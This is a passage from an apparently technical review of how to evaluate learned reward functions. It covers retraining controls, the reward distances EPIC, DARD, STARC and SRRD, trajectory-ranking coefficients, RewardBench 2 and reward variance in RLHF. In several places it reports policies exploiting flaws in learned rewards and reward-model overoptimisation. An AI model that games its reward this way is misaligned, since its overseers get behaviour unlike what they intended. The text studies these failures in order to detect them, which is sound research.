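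Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use no sampler in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*. They fit a generative model to the expert's actions, use it to estimate each action's long-run value, and compute a reward from those values. Because the method produces a reward but no policy, the natural test is to train new policies on that reward. They did this with SAC in three mazes and a simulated kitchen, with five runs each, and report that, among nine methods, theirs was best or nearly best in most settings. Over six tasks, their reward's correlation with the true reward averaged 0.77, compared with 0.66 for AIRL. The listed comparisons do not include a policy trained on the true reward, so it is hard to say how much of any shortfall in the mazes was due to SAC.

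### When the relearner is at fault

A relearner can fail even when the reward is good. It may never reach the rewarding states, or the reward may arrive too late for the optimiser to connect it with the actions that earned it. The reward's scale can also matter. Ibarz and colleagues found their optimiser so sensitive to scale that they normalised every learned reward to a standard deviation of 0.05, a value they chose by experiment. Someone who freezes a reward but forgets to normalise it could mistake a scaling problem for a wrong reward.

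*EvIL* gives some idea of how much shaping matters. After repairing the rewards, Sapora and colleagues searched for a potential that would speed up retraining. In each of 300 generations, they trained a policy with each of 64 candidate potentials and shifted the search towards the candidates whose policies learned fastest, which took 19,200 partial training runs in total. The search used only the learned reward, so it gained no information about the true one. Adding the resulting potential markedly improved retraining. Since shaping cannot change which policies are optimal, the improvement must have come from lower policy-learning error. An experimenter who retrained without the potential would have overestimated the reward error.

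Shaping can also hurt training. When Sapora and colleagues used the expert's value estimates as the potential, training improved on Ant but got worse on the other three robots, even though in theory the ideal potential is the value of each state under the optimal policy. They suspect that the estimates are accurate only for states the expert visits, which a policy early in training rarely reaches.

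The basic control is to train a policy on the true reward with the same optimiser and budget. Ibarz and colleagues' algorithm scored 106,000 in Hero, 4,640 in Montezuma's Revenge and 42,500 in Private Eye when trained on the true reward, so it can make progress in all three games where retraining failed. The control is fair only if the retrained agent gets the same demonstrations, because preference learning without them made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. The true-reward score is not an upper limit, since agents trained jointly with a learned reward averaged 52,000 in Private Eye.

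Several runs per reward help to separate a bad reward from bad luck. In the HalfCheetah design, with ten rewards and five relearners each, a reward on which all five relearners fail is more suspect than one on which two fail and three succeed. But averaging the true returns is not the best way to estimate $J(\pi_{\text{learned}})$. Suppose three relearners share one frozen reward and the best possible true return is 100:

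| Relearner | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 |
| B | 80 | 75 |
| C | 90 | 20 |

The reward error is probably nearer 80, because C comes closest to maximising the learned reward and its true return is therefore the best available estimate of what optimising that reward would achieve. Using the average true return of 45 would put the error at 55, and using the relearner with the highest true return would put it at 25. The table should also include the expert and the sampler, because if either has a learned return above 90, even C is not close to optimal under the learned reward and the estimate remains uncertain.

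Picking the best checkpoint within a run causes the same problem. A policy often improves before it starts exploiting flaws in the reward, so an experimenter who keeps the checkpoint with the highest true return may discard the evidence that the reward is faulty. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robot policies trained on frozen visual reward models, avoids this by reporting every run at iteration 40. It uses five runs per reward and evaluates them on the same 512 seeds. Its error estimates account for randomness in both training and evaluation.

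The policies in *CriticHack*, however, all start from one policy that was trained on demonstrations and then updated several times using learned rewards. One of these updates used Robometer, a reward model that the study later tests, and raised the number of times the robot handled the wrong object from 1 to 7 in 32 trials. Starting from a competent policy reduces the exploration problem, but this one may already have picked up some of Robometer's mistakes and might exploit them sooner than a new policy would.

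A cleaner version would train two policies on the learned reward, one starting from the expert's policy and the other from random weights. If the expert-initialized policy stays good and the randomly initialized one never improves, the reward is probably sound but hard to learn from. If the expert-initialized policy gets worse at the task while its return under the learned reward rises, the reward is at fault, not exploration. In small tasks, an exact planner can replace both runs.

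### The cost of retraining

Many experimenters skip retraining because it is resource-intensive. On their two higher-dimensional tasks, Chen and colleagues instead tested whether each reward separated good trajectories from bad ones and how closely it correlated with the true reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) does no retraining and compares how the learned and true rewards rank a large, varied set of trajectories. It argues that training any policy in its environments is resource-intensive, that finding an optimal one is infeasible, and that policy performance tests only the behaviour a reward ranks highest.

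The last of these objections is sound, since a relearner that goes straight to the best option doesn't show how the reward ranks the others. But the reward models of Tien and colleagues also ranked most unseen trajectories correctly, and they failed because optimisation led to behaviour unlike anything in the test set. A ranking test could have detected the spinning arm only if the test set had included a trajectory of it, and Tien and colleagues discovered that behaviour by training a policy on the reward.

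## Measuring the learned reward without training a policy

An experimenter who knows the true reward can compare it with the learned one directly. This takes much less computation than retraining, and a weak optimiser can't distort the result. But comparing the raw numbers can mislead, because rewards with very different values can have the same optimal policies, as with the shaped reward in the three-state task. Researchers have proposed several distances that ignore such harmless differences. These distances vary mainly in which transitions they use for the comparison.

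### Removing shaping and scale

Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and believed it to be the first method for evaluating rewards quantitatively without training a policy. It rewrites each reward in a standard form that is the same for every shaped version, then measures how strongly the two standard forms correlate. The standard form, or canonical reward, is

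$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(s',A,S')] - \mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(S,A,S')],$$

where $A$ is a random action and $S$ and $S'$ are random states, all independent of one another. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving $s'$ and subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$. Raising the potential of $s$ lowers the reward for every transition out of $s$ by the same amount. It therefore lowers the average that the formula subtracts, and the two changes cancel. The potential of $s'$ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes a leftover constant.

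EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards and converts it to a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Doubling a reward doesn't change $\rho$, so the distance doesn't depend on the reward's scale. The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. The experimenter has to choose the distribution of transitions used to calculate $\rho$, called the coverage distribution.

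This example calculation uses a world with two rooms, a kitchen and a hall. At each step the agent stays put or switches rooms, and it receives a reward of 4 if it ends the step in the kitchen. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5, and the potential is 20 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall. The table also includes an incorrect reward that differs from the true one only in that it gives 5 for staying in the hall.

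| Move | True | Shaped | Wrong | Canonical true | Canonical shaped | Canonical wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 | 5 | −2 | −2 | 1.125 |
| Hall to kitchen | 4 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 2 | −1.125 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 4 | −6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.375 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −20 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1.375 |

Under the shaped reward, moves from the kitchen average −13, moves from the hall average 7, and all four moves average −3. The canonical reward for going from the hall to the kitchen is therefore 14 + 0.5(−13) − 7 − 0.5(−3) = 2, the same as for the true reward.

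With equal weight on the four moves, the shaped reward differs from the true one by 10 on average, but its EPIC distance is 0. The wrong reward differs by only 1.25 on average, but its EPIC distance is 0.67. EPIC ranks the two rewards correctly, because an agent that starts in the hall and optimises the wrong reward stays there and earns nothing, while the best policy has a discounted return of 8.

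The canonical form doesn't depend on how the environment responds to actions, so EPIC can detect differences that matter only in another environment. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a three-by-three grid. If the agent always moves where it intends to, both rewards have the same optimal policy. If it sometimes slips, one of them makes a detour worthwhile because it heavily penalizes cells next to the direct route. Retraining in the grid without slipping would not reveal this difference, but EPIC detects it, with a distance of 0.27 between the two rewards.

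### How well EPIC predicted returns

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret. If $\pi_{\text{best}}$ is optimal for the true reward $R$ and $\pi_{\text{learned}}$ for the learned one, then

$$J(\pi_{\text{best}}) - J(\pi_{\text{learned}}) \leq \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D.$$

The left side is the reward error, and $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the true reward. $K$ measures how poorly the coverage distribution matches the two policies. If either policy makes some transition 50 times as often as the coverage distribution does, $K$ must be at least 50.

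The bound is loose in practice. Suppose every reward is 1 or −1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. No two policies can differ in return by more than 200, but even with $K = 1$ the bound is below 200 only if the distance is below 0.125. With uniform coverage of 100 states and four actions, $K$ could be as high as 40,000. The theorem guarantees that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but it seldom gives a useful limit on the regret from a particular learned reward.

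Gleave and colleagues therefore also tested whether the distance predicts returns. They used the maze in which Fu and colleagues had moved the wall, and trained new policies on each reward in both versions of the maze, with nine runs each. The regression model learned directly from the true reward of individual transitions. They designed the last reward, Mirage, by hand to make the distance a misleading predictor of returns. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal.

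| Reward | EPIC, random policy's data | EPIC, expert's data | EPIC, mixed data | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
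| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the learned rewards, EPIC clearly separated the two that produced good policies from the two that did not, and it ranked them in the same order regardless of which data it used. The policies trained alongside the AIRL rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, so someone who looked only at those policies would have thought the rewards were fine. The state-only version of AIRL failed even though Fu and colleagues had reported that it consistently reached the goal after the wall moved.

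Small differences in distance were less informative. The preference-based reward was further from the true reward than the regression model was, yet training on it gave the highest return in the altered maze, higher even than training on the true reward. This is possible only if the policy trained on the true reward was not optimal. Four learned rewards are too few to establish how closely distance and return are related in general, although Gleave and colleagues found that the two also moved together during reward learning.

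The Mirage results show how much the evaluation depends on which states the data cover. A random policy rarely reaches the remote spot and an expert has no reason to go there, so Mirage looks better than every learned reward on data from either one. The mixed data revealed the flaw because they combined the expert's ability to get around the wall with the random policy's tendency to wander. Gleave and colleagues knew where the flaw was, but someone testing an unfamiliar reward can't be sure that such a mixture will reach every state that matters.

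### Why a small error can lead to a large regret

Mirage is an instance of a general problem described in *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023). A test set can only show that a learned reward is accurate on the kind of data the set contains, and optimising the reward changes the data the reward is applied to.

Even a task with one step and three buttons can produce the problem. Button A is worth 1, and buttons B and C are worth 0. In the data, people press A and B equally often and press C once in every 1,000 presses. Suppose the learned reward is exactly right for A and B but assigns 2 to C. Its average error on the data is 0.002, and its EPIC distance on the same data is 0.06, about the same as for the preference-based reward in the maze. But an agent that optimises this learned reward always presses C and earns nothing, so its regret is 1, the largest possible in this task.

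The rarer the worst mistake is in the data, the more accurate the learned reward must be to rule it out. To make C look as good as A, the learned reward has to be wrong by a total of 1 on those two buttons. This adds the least to the average error when the whole error is on C, where it adds 0.001. Only an average error below 0.001 would therefore rule out the mistake. If C made up 10% of the data, an average error below 0.1 would be enough.

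The same reasoning gives a bound for any one-step task. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error on the data, and suppose neither the best policy nor the learned one chooses any action more than $K$ times as often as the data do. The learned reward can then underrate the best policy by at most $K\epsilon$ and overrate the policy it favours by at most $K\epsilon$, so

$$\text{regret} \leq 2K\epsilon.$$

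With many steps, the right side grows by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. In the example, $K$ is 1,000 because the agent presses C every time. The bound is then 4, which is uninformative in a task where no agent can lose more than 1.

Collecting more data of the same kind reduces $\epsilon$ but doesn't change $K$. Broader data reduce $K$, which is why EPIC works best when the data cover all plausible transitions. The experimenter can't fully control either quantity, since $K$ depends on a policy they haven't trained yet.

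### Transitions that cannot happen

Coverage can also be too broad. EPIC's canonical form averages over random pairs of states, many of which no single action could connect. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a learned reward has no training data for such transitions. If a household robot's reward model has to score a step in which the robot crosses the room instantly, the score will be more or less arbitrary but will still affect the EPIC distance.

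Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to choose states that the agent could actually reach:

$$C_{\text{DARD}}(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - \mathbb{E}[R(s,A,X)] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(s',A,Y)] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(X,A,Y)].$$

Here $X$ is a state that can follow $s$, and $Y$ is a state that can follow $s'$. The rest of the procedure is the same as in EPIC. The last term is a compromise, because $Y$ doesn't necessarily follow $X$ but is usually close to it.

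Wulfe and colleagues compared the distances in a version of Reacher and in Bouncing Balls, where the agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls. The table gives each reward's distances from the true reward, computed on data from a random policy, and the true return of a policy trained on that reward, averaged over five runs. The second row is a hand-made reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and is random noise on impossible ones.

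| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Noise on impossible transitions | 0.64 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.53 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.69 | 0.03 | 12.0 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.70 | 0.11 | 10.8 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, the regression model had a large EPIC distance from the true reward, even though policies trained on it did well. To check the cause, Wulfe and colleagues trained another regression model on random combinations of states, including impossible ones. Its EPIC distance was only 0.01 in Bouncing Balls and 0.03 in Reacher. This is good evidence that unreliable outputs on impossible transitions had inflated the original distances.

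The contrast in Bouncing Balls is partly built in, because Wulfe and colleagues deliberately gave the reward models an input that behaves badly when the agent teleports. Reacher is a fairer test. EPIC rated the preference-based reward there as slightly closer to the true reward than the regression model, although policies trained on the preference-based reward achieved less than half the return of those trained on the regression model. DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances of 0.05 and 0.06 barely reflect the large gap in return. Some of that gap may also come from policy-learning error, which neither distance is meant to predict.

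Unlike EPIC, DARD can't account for changes in the environment. If slipping is impossible in the transition model, DARD can't be used to predict how a reward would behave on a slippery grid. Wulfe and colleagues also found it poorly suited to tasks where neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward, such as the maze above. DARD compares each transition with its neighbours, so when the real differences are tiny, it mostly measures noise in the reward model.

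### Bounds in both directions

Both EPIC and DARD can assign a large distance to rewards that rank all policies identically. Suppose an action leads to heads or tails with equal probability. A reward of 10 for heads and 0 for tails has the same expected value as a reward of 5 for either outcome, so replacing one with the other doesn't change any policy's expected return. The canonical forms of EPIC and DARD remove shaping but not this kind of difference.

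STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that removes both, using three steps. The experimenter puts each reward in canonical form, divides it by a measure of its overall size, and calculates the distance between the results. Skalse and colleagues offer several options for each step. Their simplest canonical form uses a fixed policy $\pi$, such as one that acts at random, and the return $V^\pi(s)$ that this policy would expect from each state:

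$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S') - V^\pi(s)\big].$$

This is how much better the action is than the fixed policy's average behaviour from the same state. The expectation is only over states that can actually follow, which solves the problem with the coin. With a random policy in the two-room world, the formula gives the same canonical rewards as EPIC, because a random move is equally likely to end in either room.

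Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances limit the regret from below as well as above. Consider every pair of policies in which the learned reward rates the second at least as highly as the first. The worst-case regret is the largest true return that one could lose by switching from the first to the second, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. For any STARC distance $d$ there are positive constants $L$ and $U$ such that

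$$L\,d \;\leq\; \text{worst-case regret} \;\leq\; U\,d.$$

The upper bound means that a small distance is sufficient for low worst-case regret. The lower bound makes it necessary too, so a large distance implies high worst-case regret. EPIC has no such lower bound, and its upper bound depends on the size of the true reward instead of the range of possible returns. A reward of 1,000 for an impossible transition would loosen EPIC's bound, even though no policy could collect it.

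The worst case may still have little to do with what an agent does. In the earlier example of three destinations, where the algorithm swaps B and C, the agent goes to A anyway and has no regret. A STARC distance would be positive, however, because the learned reward ranks C above B. The positive distance is a useful warning that the reward may fail if A becomes unreachable, but it should not be read as an estimate of the reward error in the current environment.

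Skalse and colleagues measured how well different distances track the regret between optimal policies. They generated small random environments with 32 states and four actions, and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, with the same way of measuring size and distance | 0.856 |
| STARC, using sums of absolute values for both | 0.873 |

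Technical choices within a method can matter more than which method is used. Replacing EPIC's way of measuring size and distance with an unsuitable one cut its correlation from 0.778 to 0.052. The experiment used randomly generated reward functions rather than neural networks trained on data, so it doesn't test Wulfe and colleagues' objection about unreliable outputs.

In larger environments STARC has to rely on estimates, which can be poor. Skalse and colleagues estimated distances in Reacher on a scale where 0 means equivalent and 2 means opposite. A shaped copy of the true reward, whose real distance is 0, scored 0.90. A reward with a second, less important target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the negative of the true reward 1.71. The order is as expected, but an experimenter who saw only the 0.90 would think the shaped copy was seriously wrong. Skalse and colleagues think the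 method turns all estimation noise into extra distance.

### Comparing rewards from incomplete data

A reward model outputs a value for any transition, even an impossible one, but a dataset of recorded rewards has no values for unobserved transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) study how to compare rewards when transitions are missing in this way, in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. For example, a ten-by-ten grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring cell will experience fewer than 400 of them.

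Missing transitions prevent EPIC from cancelling out shaping. Its usual estimate divides each sum of rewards by the number of transitions that complete data would contain, so gaps distort the averages. Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate this with eight states and a reward that is always 1 apart from random shaping. The canonical reward for a given transition should be the same whatever the shaping, and with complete data it was. With about a third of the transitions missing, its standard deviation over 1,000 simulations was 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36.

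SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance) takes its averages over the states that follow one another in the data and adds four terms to cancel the leftover potentials. Its derived upper limit on the remaining shaping, relative to the size of the reward, is half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's, provided that the data contain nearly all the transitions that can really follow from the states involved. A smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error in every case, so the experiments matter more.

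One experiment used samples to compare a reward with a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was always 0. SRRD needed fewer transitions than EPIC or DARD to get close to 0. When the agent could move only to adjacent states, coverage stayed below 10% and EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation that did not remove shaping.

In another experiment, Nyanhongo and colleagues used the distances to identify which agent had produced a set of recordings, by finding the most similar rewards among examples from known agents. Across seven domains with four kinds of reward each, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. The gains were often modest. With AIRL rewards for a set of robot tasks, SRRD was right 91.8% of the time, EPIC 87.1% and plain correlation 85.9%. Identifying an agent is also a different problem from evaluating a learned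 reward, because two rewards inferred from the same agent can be very similar and both be wrong. Nyanhongo and colleagues did not test whether SRRD predicts the return of a policy trained on the reward.

The SRRD paper does not compare SRRD with STARC, on the grounds that STARC takes too much computation because it has to estimate a policy's returns. That concern is fair, but STARC doesn't reintroduce policy-learning error, because its policy stays fixed and doesn't have to be good.

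### Comparing rankings of trajectories

Another way to avoid the effects of shaping is to compare whole trajectories, since most of the potentials cancel when the rewards are summed. Gleave and colleagues tried this as a baseline, correlating the total true and learned rewards of complete episodes. It failed when episodes began in different states, because shaping subtracts the potential of the initial state from each return. In a task where the agent moves along a line, the baseline distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56, while their EPIC distance was below 0.001.

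The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this by comparing only trajectories with the same initial state. It also ignores the size of the returns and looks only at their order. The experimenter ranks a set of trajectories by true return and by learned return, and then calculates

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

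The Kendall rank correlation measures how closely the rankings given by two rewards agree. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. If there are no ties, a coefficient of 0.9 means that the two rewards put 95% of pairs in the same order.

The September 2026 paper *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* evaluates rewards with the coefficient instead of training policies. Its tasks are setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a simulated patient and controlling vehicles on a motorway. An insulin episode lasts 5,760 steps, so a measure that takes less compute is appealing. In the paper's method, a language model defines a few features of the task, and their weights are learned from preferences over imagined trajectories. The baseline asks a language model to write the reward directly. When both worked from a realistic written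 description of the goal, with a language model judging the preferences, the method had a coefficient of 0.85 for one insulin reward, compared with 0.27 for the baseline. For one traffic reward, the method's coefficient was about zero and the baseline's was again 0.27.

A high coefficient is weak evidence about what an optimiser will do. The paper's evaluation uses 500 trajectories, which make 124,750 pairs. If a learned reward ranked them perfectly except for putting the worst trajectory at the top, only 499 pairs would be in the wrong order and the coefficient would be 0.992. But an agent that picked the highest-ranked trajectory would pick the worst one. Tien and colleagues' Reacher reward had a similar problem. Its accuracy on unseen pairs was equivalent to a coefficient of about 0.93, yet the policy trained on it usually failed.

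This is harder to detect because the 500 trajectories come from stages in the training of a policy on the true reward. They probably range from poor to good behaviour, but that training doesn't search for behaviour that the learned reward overrates. Adding trajectories from even a short training run on the learned reward would make the test more demanding, but it would use some of the computation the coefficient was supposed to save.

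RiskyPath showed that a learned reward can rank trajectories correctly but still rank policies incorrectly when outcomes depend on chance. EPIC and STARC are less prone to this problem because they account for the size of differences in reward.

### Using a distance to explain a failed policy

Suppose a policy trained on a learned reward performs badly. If the distance between the learned and true rewards is very small, and it was measured over transitions that include those made by both the failed policy and a good one, then policy-learning error is the more likely explanation. The experimenter should then try a better optimiser or more helpful reward shaping before collecting more human data.

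A large distance is harder to interpret because it can grow without new policies getting worse, as in McKinney and colleagues' ten-by-ten grid. Gleave and colleagues show with an extreme case that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment. If the next state is random regardless of what the agent does, all policies earn the same, and even a completely wrong reward causes no regret. STARC's lower bound doesn't contradict this, because it uses the transitions of one environment.

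Calculating the distance on several kinds of data is therefore safer than relying on a single figure. Mirage's distance rose from 0.02 to 0.40 when the coverage changed, and that increase was more informative than either number alone. The most useful states to test are those visited by the suspect policy, but collecting them requires training a policy. A direct comparison can then show whether the reward is wrong in those states, which the policy's return alone cannot.

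### When nobody knows the true reward

All these comparisons need a reference reward, and the true reward is usually unavailable outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest building a substitute from a large set of human data and reusing it to test rewards learned from less data. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the substitute, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward. This saves effort when querying the true reward is laborious, but someone must still be able to query it to establish the 0.05.

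They also propose comparing learned rewards with one another. If models trained by different methods form a cluster, they are more likely to be right. The argument is stronger if the models also learned from different data. Models that all learned from Tien and colleagues' Reacher preferences, for example, could be close together because they all wrongly reward fast joint movement.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell examined the reward model directly. They used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a network's output, and also changed the inputs to see how the output responded. They found that learned rewards often relied on incidental features of the environment. In one test, adding a second goal to the grid showed that the model's rule gave the correct rewards only when there was one goal.

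Inspecting a learned reward runs into the same ambiguity as comparing raw numbers. Michaud and colleagues found that saliency methods often highlighted irrelevant changes in the output, and concluded that interpreting rewards may need quite different techniques from interpreting policies. Shaping can cause such changes by making a reward respond strongly to features that have no effect on the best policy. Nyanhongo and colleagues recommend removing shaping before interpreting a reward. Even then, someone has to think of the right input to try. A researcher who mapped the Reacher model's responses to ordinary arm movements might see that speed mattered a little, but not foresee that an agent would fold its arm and spin.

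## Reward-model tests for language models and robots

Developers of language models and robots have no true reward for a helpful answer or a tidy kitchen, so they test a reward model on a fixed set of answers or recordings that people or programs have already judged. Some researchers then train a policy with the same reward model and check whether the benchmark score predicted how good the policy would be.

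Other researchers create an artificial reward and treat it as the true one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). One reward model, called the gold model, replaces the human judge. A second reward model learns from the gold model's judgements, and the policy is optimised against this second model. The gold score serves as the true return and can fall if optimisation continues for too long. Ibarz and colleagues had used game scores in a similar way. Unlike a game score, a gold model is a neural network, so people may dislike answers that it scores highly.

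### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused requests that people had sent to chatbots. For most prompts, the model scores one right answer and three wrong ones, and passes only if the right answer scores highest. Guessing therefore passes 25% of the time, compared with 50% on a test that uses pairs. A model that ranks the right answer above each wrong one 80% of the time, with independent errors, would pass 80% of pairs but only 51% of these prompts.

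The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For those questions, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. Otherwise a policy could gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than by correcting a mistake. The best reward model in the 2025 results scored 84.1% overall, with 98.4% for staying on topic but only 66.3% for precise instructions.

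Malik and colleagues first compared these scores with results from best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. They generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests and had 113 reward models choose among them. The correlation between the benchmark score and the average quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring of the 16 candidates, so it has no policy-learning error relative to those candidates. Any shortfall from the best one is reward error. Choosing among 16 answers is also much like choosing among four, so a strong correlation is not surprising. The wide range of reward models, from poor to excellent, probably strengthened the correlation too.

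The benchmark was less informative about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. Very low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but suitable reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged around 60 on the nine tests. The results use the best intermediate checkpoint for each reward model, so they may miss later exploitation of the reward.

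Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse in PPO because they came from a different lineage, meaning they were built from a different starting model than the policy. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu 3 8B policy, even though Instruct and Tulu descend from the same base model and differ in their further training. Reward models whose training prompts differed from those used in PPO also did worse, though the effect was smaller. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of using the finished reward model directly.

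### Correct rewards that are hard to optimise

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be a poor training signal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned reward and the second term is a penalty that grows as the policy $\pi$ moves away from its starting point $\pi_0$. The algorithm samples answers from the policy and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the likely answers all have nearly the same reward, none is far above average and the policy barely changes. The objective is flat around the starting policy.

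Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y'))^2\big],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two answers that the policy independently gives to the same prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while variance depends on the gaps between them.

Razin and colleagues show that low variance makes the higher derivatives small as well as the gradient, so a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

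A prompt with three possible answers, one good, one bad and one gibberish, illustrates the problem. The policy gives the good and bad answers with equal probability and almost never produces the gibberish.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | 50% | 0 | 0.98 | −1 |
| Gibberish | almost 0% | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |

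Model A ranks all three pairs correctly, while model B gets two right because it ranks gibberish above the bad answer. Both models' rewards range from −1 to 1, but nearly all of A's range separates the gibberish, which the policy never produces, from the other two answers. A's reward variance is therefore 0.0001, compared with 1 for B.

Suppose a single parameter, the log odds of the good answer, controls the policy. If $p$ is the probability of the good answer and $\Delta$ is the gap between the rewards for the good and bad answers, the gradient of expected reward is $\Delta\,p(1-p)$. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about $13.3/\Delta$ units of time with continuous training and no penalty. This is 664 units with A and 6.6 with B, so the policy learns 100 times as fast from the less accurate model.

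With the penalty, the difference remains however long training continues. The best policy under the penalised objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(\hat r/\lambda)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\lambda = 0.05$, model A makes the good answer only $e^{0.02/0.05} \approx 1.5$ times as likely as the bad one, so the good answer's probability stops at 60%.

Model A has no reward error, so the whole loss is policy-learning error, even though the same optimiser works well with model B. The problem is therefore neither a wrong reward nor a faulty optimiser. One remedy is to change the reward, even though it is correct, so that it separates the likely answers more widely.

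Razin and colleagues tested the theory with a gold model as the true reward. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They also made a copy of the true reward that ranked answers in the same order but with smaller gaps between their scores, and put all the rewards on a common scale. The table shows some of these rewards.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
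|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the copy with smaller gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one learned reward worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner than those from the true reward and could reverse.

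After one epoch, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The second correlation is negative partly because the experiment included a reward designed to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. Averaging variance with accuracy gave a correlation of 0.94, which makes sense because a policy needs a reward that is both informative and accurate. In a separate experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but true reward rose less because the model was too inaccurate.

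The theory helps explain why RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-N performance better than PPO performance. Best-of-N uses only the reward model's ranking of answers, so a perfectly accurate model is optimal for it, however small the gaps between scores. The theory might also explain the lineage effect, since a reward model that separates one policy's answers well may give another policy's answers nearly equal scores. But the effect could also occur because a reward model from another lineage misranks the policy's answers. Measuring both reward variance and accuracy on those answers would distinguish the two explanations.

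### Similar scores, very different policies

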